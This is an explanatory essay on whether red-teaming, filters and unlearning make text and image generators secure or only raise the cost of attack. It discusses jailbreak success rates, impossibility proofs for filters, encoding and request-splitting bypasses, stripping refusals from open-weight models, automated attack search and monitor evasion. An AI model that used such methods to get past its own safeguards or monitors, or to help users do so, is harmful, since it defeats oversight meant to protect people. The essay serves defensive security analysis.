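# Do red-teaming, filters and unlearning make image and language generators secure, or only costlier to attack?

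## The defences, the attackers and what "secure" could mean

Text and image generators, such as those behind ChatGPT and Midjourney, are computer models that produce writing or pictures from a request. They learn from huge collections of examples, and the learning that lets them explain chemistry or draw a face also lets them produce things their developers do not want to give anyone, such as working malware, laboratory guidance for a weapon, or a sexual picture of a real person who never agreed to it. A safeguard is any technical measure for stopping such output. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and three other practices can supplement or test that training. In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its faults, either with its owner's consent or in the public interest. A filter is a separate component that screens requests, outputs or the model's internal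 signals and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material.

The same test results can support opposite answers about whether these practices make a generator secure, because "secure" could mean that no attack succeeds or that attacks take longer. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of tests by this UK government body on more than 30 leading systems. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they attacked, but a newer system held an expert off for over seven hours, while one six months older had lasted ten minutes. In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government says that every system "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass" and calls the longer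 time "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

Safeguards matter more when the model behind them can do more harm. The Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The testers ran the model without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. A setup error also gave it more initial access than they had intended, as Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The testers listed several barriers to a real attack, including safeguards, monitoring, and the difficulty of getting into a network and staying unnoticed there.

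### From request to output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its knowledge sits in its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. From the request and whatever part of the answer already exists, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the calculation again until the answer is complete. In symbols, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

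P(answer | request) = P(token₁ | request) × P(token₂ | request, token₁) × …

When a chatbot declines a request, it does so because a refusal was a likely continuation, not because this procedure included looking up a rule about what the model may tell people. Rewording the request can make a refusal less likely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the science, divides the training that produces a model's weights into stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model most of its knowledge, both harmful and harmless. Post-training is shorter and shapes behaviour. For example, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred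 kinds of answer more likely.

A diffusion model, the classic kind of image generator, learns to clean up noise. Developers take a captioned picture x₀ and mix in random noise ε by degrees:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t grows, so the early versions look almost untouched and the last is close to pure static. The model receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, which a separate text encoder has turned into numbers, and estimates the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure static, subtracts part of the estimated noise, and repeats. The caption influences the estimate at every step, so a request for a red barn produces a picture of one.

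Not all newer image generators work this way. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced one that sits inside the language model. It is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. *Image generator from GPT-4o*, from heise online, contrasts the two approaches.

### Where each defence sits

Refusal training changes the model's weights. During post-training, developers show the model harmful requests together with the refusals they want. They usually also construct attacks and train the model against them, but they need specific examples of failure to train on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which attackers look for new attacks and developers update the model after each discovery.

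Unlearning also changes the weights, but it aims to remove the knowledge itself. Refusal training leaves a model able to describe a forbidden subject but unlikely to do so. After unlearning, the model should respond like one that was never trained on the subject. The image version, called concept erasure, alters a generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen subject. One method trains the generator to make the same noise estimate for a caption that names the subject as for a neutral caption.

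Unlearning may suppress the material, so that it stays in the weights but the model does not express it, or remove it, so that the model would have to learn it again. The two outcomes can look identical from the outside. The distinction is also easy to lose because the short entry on unlearning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses both "suppress" and "removing" for the same techniques. One way to tell them apart is relearning, which is further training that brings the material back. If a little training on loosely related data restores everything, the material was probably only suppressed.

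Filters check what goes into and comes out of a model without changing its weights. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a typical arrangement for a hosted image generator. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policy, before the image generator receives anything. A second model, trained to reason about safety, then checks all the input text and images, and later the generated picture before the user sees it. In a test using prompts OpenAI wrote to provoke forbidden images, 77.0% ended in a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% showed the user an unsafe picture.

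Adding layers of defence blocks more prohibited output but also more permitted requests. When OpenAI (2025) replayed thousands of its red-teamers' conversations against the GPT-4o image generator, the filters alone kept the output within policy 95.5% of the time. Adding refusals by the chat model raised that to 97.1%, but the system's score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. These were adversarial conversations, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer wrongful refusals.

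Red-teaming differs from the other defences because it finds weaknesses but does not block attacks. In August 2023, thousands of people attacked eight language models in a public contest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained afterwards that the term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military simulations, in which the enemy team was red, and reached AI through cybersecurity. CSET also warned that organisations use the term differently and that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe. Today the work is partly automated. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Institute's red team used software to send thousands of prompts to one chatbot. Red-teaming improves security only if somebody fixes the weaknesses it finds, by retraining the model or adjusting a filter.

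### What the attacker can reach

How many of these defences an attacker faces depends on their access to the model. Most people can only send requests to a hosted model, which runs on its owner's servers. The owner can then use every defence, and can also watch for suspicious patterns, ban accounts and fix weaknesses after learning of them.

Some owners also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the owner's servers train a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy. The customer never sees the weights but can change them, which may weaken the refusals trained into the model or bring back unlearned material. Filters can still work, because the owner runs them around the copy and can also screen the uploaded examples. The AI Security Institute counts fine-tuning among the kinds of access that may add weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

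Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so they can switch off its filters. Refusal training does little better, because basic techniques remove it cheaply, according to the AI Security Institute. The developer cannot patch or recall the downloaded copies. Protection can survive if the model really does not hold some material, either because unlearning removed it or because developers kept it out of the training data. In that case, neither prompting the model nor removing its filters will produce the material. But somebody with the right data could still teach it to the model, so the strength of the protection depends on what that data and training would cost.

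### Who attacks, and how researchers keep score

Attackers differ in what they need as much as in skill. A curious user tries a trick from social media to see whether it works, and gives up after an evening. Someone with a single target, say a person who wants a fake sexual image of a former partner, needs one success and may retry for days. An organised group has money, specialists and patience. It often wants help with a long task, such as every stage of a network intrusion, which requires many accurate answers in a row.

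A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should prevent. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. The result depends heavily on which of these a study counts and how many tries the attacker gets. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. A developer could truthfully describe that defence as stopping 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed about half the time.

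For the organised group, the better measure is whether a universal jailbreak exists, meaning a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. Studies set different thresholds for this. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by an AI security nonprofit, requires success on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. The AI Security Institute looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, thinks much of the public confusion comes from these differing standards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he notes that breaking a model looks very easy on Twitter and very hard in some company papers. Getting a chatbot to make one toxic remark exposes a real weakness, but it has little bearing on whether the model would guide a stranger through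 a long and dangerous procedure. Developers also guard some subjects far more heavily than others, so a model that makes toxic remarks can still be well defended against dangerous biology requests.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack to beat a particular defence. OpenAI notes that its 1.09% figure applies to a fixed set of test prompts. The figure is useful for comparing one version of a product with the next, but it is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop someone who studies why it blocked one request and changes the next accordingly.

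### Three readings of "secure"

People who call a generator secure, or deny it, may have any of these in mind:

1. No bypass exists. Nobody, with any amount of effort, can get the forbidden output.
2. A bypass costs more than the attacker can or will pay.
3. Less harm occurs in the world than would have occurred without the safeguard.

Testing can reveal a bypass, but it cannot prove that none exists, because nobody can try every possible request. Only a mathematical proof could do that, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current proof methods do not scale to large models.

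A safeguard that stops a curious user may be useless against an organised group. Researchers therefore estimate the cost to break a safeguard, meaning the money, expert time or computation it takes to find a working attack. Davies uses the hours the red team spent and calls them a "pretty rough metric". Finding an attack and using it require separate effort. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no money or effort until the owner fixes the fault.

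Security could also mean less harm, which does not depend only on whether a safeguard holds or how hard it is to break. A jailbreak may produce advice that is wrong or that a novice could not follow, which is why the AI Security Institute cautions that its measure of compliance may not track risk. A safeguard may also hold while the attacker gets the same help from another model. Delaying harm counts too. Dangerous abilities tend to become cheaper and more widespread with time, and strong safeguards on the leading systems can create what the Institute calls an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about an ability but attackers cannot yet easily use it. Reduced harm is much harder to measure than the time a red team needs, because researchers cannot easily count attacks that never happened.

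Some people call a system secure only if no bypass exists, and they conclude that red-teaming, filters and unlearning, as they stand, do not provide security. Others define security as making attacks harder, and they count delayed or prevented harm as the benefit. A third group hopes developers can remove the dangerous material from the model itself, so that a bypass would have nothing left to reach, even if the attacker had the weights.

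## The view that these defences are not security

People who say these defences are not security want a safeguard to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied that standard to systems that recognise images. They also pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that no method does. Several researchers have gone further and tried to prove that no filter could meet the standard.

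### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims to prove that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. He uses "guardrails" to mean nearly everything a developer does to enforce a policy, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering and monitoring. Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST, the US government's standards institute, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his paper in May 2026.

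He assumes little. Whatever an AI system does is computation, so he models a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it receives a proof it can verify. Users can write prompts of any length, so there are infinitely many prompts. Infinitely many of those break the policy, because anyone can pad a forbidden prompt with harmless words to make a longer forbidden one.

The next step comes from Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no consistent, finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of programs. Pick a large number n and a forbidden prompt x, and consider this statement:

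T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

T must be true for some forbidden prompts. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, each outputs at most one prompt, and the forbidden prompts never run out. Now suppose the checker could verify T for one of them. Then somebody could write a program that works through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof of T, and then outputs the prompt in question. This program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed set of instructions of length c:

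length ≈ log₂ n + c

The number one million takes only 20 bits to write down, so for a large enough n the whole program is far shorter than n bits. But it outputs x, and the checker has verified that no program this short outputs x. This contradiction means the checker can never verify T, even though T is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Vassilev concludes from this that some prompts will get past any policy. He adds a second theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. He argues that the limits are so high that nobody has the resources to test every prompt they allow.

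Vassilev's conclusion about jailbreaks does not follow from the theorem alone. The theorem is about whether a checker can prove how long a program must be to print a certain prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. The theorem applies in full even to a useless filter that blocks every request, yet nothing gets past that filter. The conclusion therefore needs another premise, that the filter lets legitimate requests through, and Vassilev omits it. He is probably right anyway, for reasons that other researchers have argued more directly.

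### Filters that have to judge meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from the premise that a useful filter must sort text by its meaning. Language models also write computer code, and the meaning of code is what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that if a description of behaviour, such as "acts as malware", fits some programs and not others, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it fits.

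Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that tests the even numbers above two in order and does something forbidden only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or refuted it. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so nobody can currently certify it. A gatekeeper who watches it run would catch a violation, but could not conclude from a million uneventful steps that the next one will be safe.

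The gatekeeper could refuse every program it cannot certify, though it would also refuse some harmless ones. The theorem in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) allows this, because it rules out only a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program and no harmless ones.

Ordinary prose raises a similar problem. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a forbidden text is still forbidden when written in a code that the reader can undo. If a filter permits some outputs and forbids others, some code pairs forbidden texts with permitted ones, one to one. If the model can apply any code and the user can reverse it, any permitted text could be an encoded forbidden one. The filter receives only the text, with no record of which codes the user can reverse, so to be safe it would have to forbid every text it permits. A filter that judges outputs by meaning must therefore forbid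 everything or permit everything.

Users can also request the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations and assemble them later. Each part may be harmless on its own, so a filter that checks outputs one at a time may block none of them, even if it judges each one perfectly.

Both arguments depend on strong assumptions, which Glukhov and colleagues discuss openly. The argument about codes requires a model that can carry out any transformation without mistakes, which models in 2023 often could not do, though more capable models come closer. It also covers only filters that look at the output alone, not those that check the request and the answer together or read the model's internal signals. Splitting a request works only for someone who knows how the parts fit together. At the extreme, a user could get any text out of a model one letter at a time, but would have to know the text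 already. Splitting should therefore help an expert who wants to save time more than a novice without a plan, although Glukhov and colleagues note that the model might sometimes supply the plan too.

Goldwasser, Kreuter and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that, for some language models, no efficient filter with less computing power than the model can pick out the harmful prompts. Filters have to run on every request, so one as large as the model would be expensive. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and shows that such models exist, but it does not show that any particular product is one of them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) summarises the work more broadly, saying that systems with filters "can never be completely safe".

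### How hard the bypass is to find

A combination lock also has a guaranteed bypass, since some sequence of digits opens it. Buyers know this and care about how long a thief would need to find the sequence. The theorems do not establish how long an attacker would need to bypass a filter. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed theorems of this kind and concluded that some rule out a 100% guarantee of security. They also warned that hidden assumptions limit where certain theorems apply. Pérez-Acle states that his theorems give no probability of harm. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical", so a program that defeats the gatekeeper is more likely to be designed than to arise by chance.

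That is less comforting than it sounds, because attackers design such cases. Nobody can calculate how much work it takes to get past a filter, whereas the owner of a lock can count the combinations and be fairly confident that a thief has to try them one by one. In NIST's June 2026 announcement, Vassilev says that finding and exploiting unknown flaws in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a nation state. He thinks human language offers practically unlimited ways to hide a harmful intent.

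Even so, Vassilev, like Glukhov and colleagues, recommends defences. Vassilev wants constant red-teaming and updates, until an attack takes more resources than attackers have. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users. The theorems count against the claim that no bypass exists, but they don't establish how many resources a bypass takes. Vassilev's result covers only systems that still contain the dangerous information, so it is not an argument against removing that information.

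### Red-teaming as theatre

A filter can be well tested even if it cannot be perfect, and companies often answer doubts about their safeguards by pointing to their red-teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied what the term covered. They examined six exercises with public reports: one each on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two on versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the public contest of August 2023. They also classified 104 research papers and read comments that companies, academics and civil society groups had sent to NIST. Their evidence comes from an early period, when a US presidential order had just mentioned red-teaming eight times without saying who should do it or what should happen afterwards.

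They found little agreement about what red-teaming is. Some organisations tested once and others in repeated rounds. One exercise looked for risks to national security, while others had the much vaguer aim of finding "harmful" behaviour. Two exercises lasted six or seven months, but in others crowdworkers and contest participants had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some testers kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it gave quick results.

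The 104 research papers were uneven too. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues think researchers have spent too much effort on the disputed kind. Their sorting is debatable, though, since they count bomb-making instructions among the disputed harms.

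Public disclosure varied just as much. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of specific harmful outputs, and only one to the release of a full set of 38,961 attacks. None had a complete public account of its costs. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no exercise led a developer to withhold its model. The developers may have fixed the problems, or they may have been unwilling to stop a release whatever the testers found. Outsiders often could not tell which, because developers seldom gave details of the fixes and had no common way to report whether they worked. Feffer and colleagues also suspect a conflict of interest, in that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release and outside testers usually lack the power to block one.

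Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues criticise the habit of presenting red-teaming, as public documents define it, as "a panacea for every possible risk". They write that such gestures "verge on security theater". They accept that companies may red-team effectively in private, and report that in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to what people claim based on the tests. A reader learns very little from knowing only that a company red-teamed its model, but the flaws the red team found are still real, and the company can fix them.

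Similar complaints continued after 2024. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for focusing too narrowly on technical faults in models. Microsoft's own red team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current red-teaming efforts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

### The record of adversarial examples

For more than a decade, researchers have been building and breaking defences for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could evade ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples. The following year, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who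 proposed these defences had claimed that all nine held up against an attacker with full access to the classifier.

Attackers usually look for a suitable change to a picture by calculating the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error responds to a small change in each pixel. Seven of the nine defences depended on making the gradient useless, some by design and some by accident. Standard attacks then failed, and the designers mistook this for robustness. Athalye and colleagues tailored an attack to each defence, and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The classifier labelled between 0% and 9% of the altered pictures correctly with the six defences, and 55% with the seventh. The designers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

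The other two defences performed as their designers had claimed. Both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the better one kept accuracy at a modest 47%.

After 2018 more designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen newer defences whose designers had already tried such attacks. They had to tune their attack carefully to each defence, and no single strategy would have beaten them all. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews this history and finds no fully satisfactory defence even now. Training on adversarial examples still works, but it scales badly to large models and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only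 changes even smaller than imperceptible ones. Researchers got similar results in 2025 when they used adaptive attacks against language-model defences.

This record is a good reason to distrust a defence that has only faced attacks designed for something else. It does not prove that every defence will fail, and a hosted chatbot differs from these classifiers in ways that mostly help the defender. The attackers in 2018 had the classifier's weights, which the owner of a hosted model keeps private. They often needed only a wrong label, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon needs many correct answers. The published defences also did not change, while a company can watch for attacks and update its filters. But the image attackers had to keep their changes too small to notice, and a chatbot user can type anything.

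Athalye and colleagues also reject the idea that slowing an attacker down counts as robustness. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. This is hard to dispute when the difference is nine seconds, but it is less convincing for the rise from ten minutes to over seven hours that the AI Security Institute measured, since many attackers do not have an expert who can spend that long on an attack.

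## The view that raising the cost is what security means

Blaze explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) that good and bad safes differ in how long they take to open, what the burglar needs and how much evidence the break-in leaves. Many security practitioners judge computer systems the same way. Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that defenders win when breaking into a system costs the attacker more than it earns. By that standard, knowing that every generator has a bypass does very little to establish whether any of them is secure.

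### Safes and ciphers

UL, an American testing organisation, rates the best safes to resist attack for only 15, 30 or 60 minutes. UL (2009) lists classes from TL-15, for safes that resist tools, to TXTL-60X6, for safes that also resist torches and explosives. Blaze explains that testers have excellent equipment and laboratory conditions, so a real burglar would usually need longer.

The US government rates secure filing cabinets by how long they withstand different kinds of break-in. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a Class 5 cabinet withstands 20 hours of work by someone who wants to leave no trace, but only ten minutes by someone who doesn't mind leaving damage. Ten minutes is enough if a guard walks past every five minutes, but it gives very little protection in an empty building.

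Ciphers, which scramble messages so that only someone with the key can read them, have ratings too. The glossary entry for NIST's *security strength* defines a cipher's strength as the amount of work it takes to break. For a strength of S bits:

work ≈ 2ˢ operations

Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would break an 80-bit cipher in about two weeks, but would need about ten trillion years for a 128-bit one. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient. The 128-bit cipher counts as secure even though an attacker with enough time could read the message.

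Generators are more like safes than ciphers, because testers have to attack them and time how long it takes, as the AI Security Institute did. Blaze warns that even a safe's rating is not a true minimum, because a burglar may have a better tool than the testers had. But engineers understand steel well, and safe-breaking tools change slowly. Jailbreaking is much newer, so a seven-hour result from one expert is weaker evidence than a 15-minute rating on a safe.

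### What the defenders are aiming for

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out on over 100 products by October 2024. The last is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". The team argues that people make mistakes and that an attacker with enough resources will always get in. It also cites theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Refusal training makes that prompt harder to find. The team therefore wants attacks to cost more, ideally much more, than they are worth to the attacker.

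At the time, the team thought most models were far from that point. Jailbreaking them took little effort, and simple handmade attacks often worked as well as methods that need heavy computation and full access to the model. Attackers therefore had no reason to use anything more sophisticated. A shortage of sophisticated attacks may be a sign of weak defences rather than unskilled attackers.

Microsoft's main remedy is to repeat rounds of attack and repair, as it did with its Phi-3 language models. The red team attacks, others fix the weaknesses it finds, and the team attacks again. Because a fix can create a new weakness, the team thinks repeated rounds may raise the cost of an attack more than a single round would. Laws can raise it further by requiring better security and punishing attackers.

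The team hopes that prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, will become less of a problem, as buffer overflows have. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a part of memory than fits there, which can let an attacker take control. These flaws still exist, but better engineering has made them much less of a problem than they were in the early 2000s. The comparison is optimistic because a programmer can check exactly whether data fits into memory, but nobody has an exact test for whether a piece of text will make a model misbehave.

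Vassilev told NIST that he wants new exploits to cost more than attackers have, while Microsoft compares the cost with what the attacker stands to gain. Either obstacle is enough to stop an attack. A fanatic who values success enormously might be unable to pay for it, and a criminal with enough money might see no profit in it. Vassilev also wants organisations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

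### When an attack pays

Suppose a gang of extortionists wants a generator's help with malware. On average, attacking the generator pays if

p × G > F + U + E

Here p is the chance that the scheme succeeds, and G is the gain if it does. F is the cost of finding an attack that breaks the safeguard. U is the cost of using that attack, including accounts, computing time and the hours spent checking the answers. E is the expected penalty, which is the chance that the gang is caught multiplied by what it would then lose.

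In an invented example, the gang has a 40% chance of gaining $50,000, so the average gain is $20,000. Finding the attack costs $14,000 and using it costs $1,000. A 10% chance of losing $20,000 adds $2,000. The total cost is $17,000, which is less than the average gain, so the gang goes ahead.

If the developer makes the attack harder to find, so that F rises to $18,000, the total becomes $21,000 and the attack no longer pays. Raising the chance of catching the gang from 10% to 30% has the same effect, even though the safeguard is no harder to break. The attack also stops paying if less reliable answers cut the chance of success to 30%, because the average gain then falls to $15,000.

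The gang pays F before it makes any money and can't recover it, so once it has a working attack, it will carry on as long as p × G exceeds U + E. In the example, that is $20,000 against $3,000. A high cost to break discourages people from starting, but it doesn't stop someone who has already finished the search.

Real figures for such calculations are much harder to get because, as Schneier notes in *Economics of Information Security*, many of the quantities are difficult to determine and change quickly. Some people also jailbreak chatbots for fun rather than money, and for them searching for a jailbreak is part of the gain.

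### What sharing does to the price

Once someone finds a jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort, whereas a burglar who drills through one safe still has to drill through the next. Schechter and Smith studied the same problem in ordinary software, years before ChatGPT, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* They asked how much security a product needs when many organisations install it and a thief can use one flaw against all of them. They also showed that these organisations can protect themselves better by helping to protect each other.

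If people use an attack n times before the owner fixes the fault, and they split the cost of finding it equally, the cost per use is

F / n + U + E

Suppose an attack costs $14,000 to find. If 1,000 people each use it once and the model's owner never patches it, each person's share is $14. If the owner patches every such attack after one use, each success costs the full $14,000.

Patching after 100 uses would raise each user's share of the cost to $140. Without patching, the developer would have to make the attack ten times harder to find to reach the same share with 1,000 users. Detection, bans and patches therefore matter as much as how hard the first break is.

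Owners have to notice an attack before they can patch against it, and they are more likely to notice one that many people use, so attackers have a reason to keep good jailbreaks private. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview with FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave, compares jailbreaks for the best-defended systems to zero-days, which are flaws that only the attacker knows about. A private attack may last longer, but fewer people share its cost. Vassilev points out that attackers soon try an exploit on other systems with the same weakness, so one owner's patch may not end its use.

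Bans raise the cost of use, but often not by much. Gleave says everyone he knows in China has a Claude account, although Anthropic has moved to block accounts there. Resellers make it cheap to replace a banned account. He suggests a minimum deposit, which would make replacement expensive without requiring proof of identity. Suppose someone needs 200 harmful answers and loses an account after every ten. Twenty accounts at $2 each would cost $40, but losing a $100 deposit on each would raise the total to $2,040.

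A higher risk of punishment can deter people whom a lock would not. *Information Security Economics* describes a 1997 analysis of Lojack, an anti-theft system for cars. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell sharply because trading in stolen cars had become too dangerous. For someone attacking a chatbot, the equivalent would be a realistic chance of prosecution, which is a far stronger deterrent than losing a $2 account.

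All of this depends on the owner running the model. The owner of an open-weight model cannot patch the copies people have downloaded, so an attack can be reused without limit, and each user's share of the effort of finding the attack shrinks towards zero as reuse grows.

For hosted models, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches how a developer could use red-team results to estimate risk. The developer hires people who are better at evading safeguards than the novices it is worried about, and pays them well if they get answers while avoiding bans. It may patch what they find but may not otherwise train the system on their attacks, since the system could then look stronger against this team than against other attackers. The developer uses the team's effort to calculate how much the generator would help real attackers. The calculation must also set an upper bound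 on the risk over at least the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Much of the result depends on experts' estimates, so it can be wrong even if the calculation is long and careful.

### Using the delay

A safeguard that eventually fails can still prevent harm if people use the adaptation buffer, the period when defenders know about an ability but attackers can't yet easily use it. According to the AI Security Institute, safeguards on the leading systems can only delay the spread of such an ability, because more and more developers can afford to build systems that have it, and it becomes very hard to ensure that they all restrict its use.

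Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, makes the fullest case for planning around this period. She estimates that a task needing a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She argues that trying to restrict such an ability forever would require ever more invasive surveillance and would still fail. She would rather use the time to train the operators of power grids and other essential services, build better defensive software, and plan for recovery. For biological threats, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of work she has in mind.

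*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the general principle of reducing the harm an AI ability causes once it has spread to a given extent. A hospital that installs a security update does this without making any chatbot harder to jailbreak.

Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or by recognising the danger earlier, but the buffer may still be too short. In December 2025 the Institute, using outside data, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Some hospitals take over a year to install security patches, according to The Cognitive Revolution. If an ability to attack hospital networks spread that fast, attackers would have it before those hospitals had fixed the faults they already knew about. A delay helps only to the extent that people prepare during it, and a company that advertises its safeguards usually has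 no control over that preparation.

### When searching becomes cheap

Automation threatens the whole approach, because it can reduce the cost to break a safeguard without any change to the safeguard. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability r, the average cost of finding an attack is

F = c / r

If each attempt costs $7 and one in 2,000 succeeds, an attacker spends $14,000 on average to get one success. If software makes the same attempts for seven cents each, the attacker spends $140. The developer can restore the original cost only by making success 100 times rarer. A cipher's users could respond with a slightly longer key, since seven extra bits make the search 128 times as long. Filters have no equivalent of a longer key, and making them stricter means refusing more legitimate requests.

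Cheaper attacks also give attackers more targets. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* describes a simple model that Carlini and colleagues published in May 2025 for attacks on software. They multiply the profit per exploit by the number of victims, then subtract the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. When that cost collapses, attackers can make money from victims who previously weren't worth attacking.

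Defenders can automate too. Microsoft built PyRIT, a free tool that runs many kinds of attack at scale, and its red team uses it to find faults that developers can fix before release. An automated search of a hosted model also sends many requests, which the owner may notice. FAR.AI's automated attacks found universal jailbreaks in two leading models for under $300 each but none in two others, although these attacks did not adapt to refusals. Automation has clearly made some systems cheap to break, but not yet all of them. Any estimate of F needs a date, because it will probably be outdated soon.

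### When price does not deter

Someone who wants to kill thousands of people may value success so highly that no realistic cost outweighs it. The break-even calculation then won't deter them, and only Vassilev's version of the goal still works, because the attacker may lack the resources. Fast patching is also less reassuring, since forcing the next attacker to find a new jailbreak matters little if the first use of the old one leads to an epidemic.

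Making attacks harder still reduces the number of people who can try. Building a weapon also takes many steps, which may give the model's owner many chances to notice. If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each harmful request, and the chances are independent, someone who needs 50 answers has about an 8% chance of getting them all unnoticed (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). But the chances may not be independent. A jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may get past it 50 times, in which case the extra steps add almost no protection.

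Gleave still finds the many-steps argument persuasive. He worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade and was convinced for most of it that the problem was unsolvable. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs long, detailed help from a language model, because the attacker must keep the model from refusing over thousands of words without triggering any monitor. He is less hopeful about requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses. He also thinks biology leaves less room for adaptation than computing, since programmers can rewrite vulnerable software but nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses.

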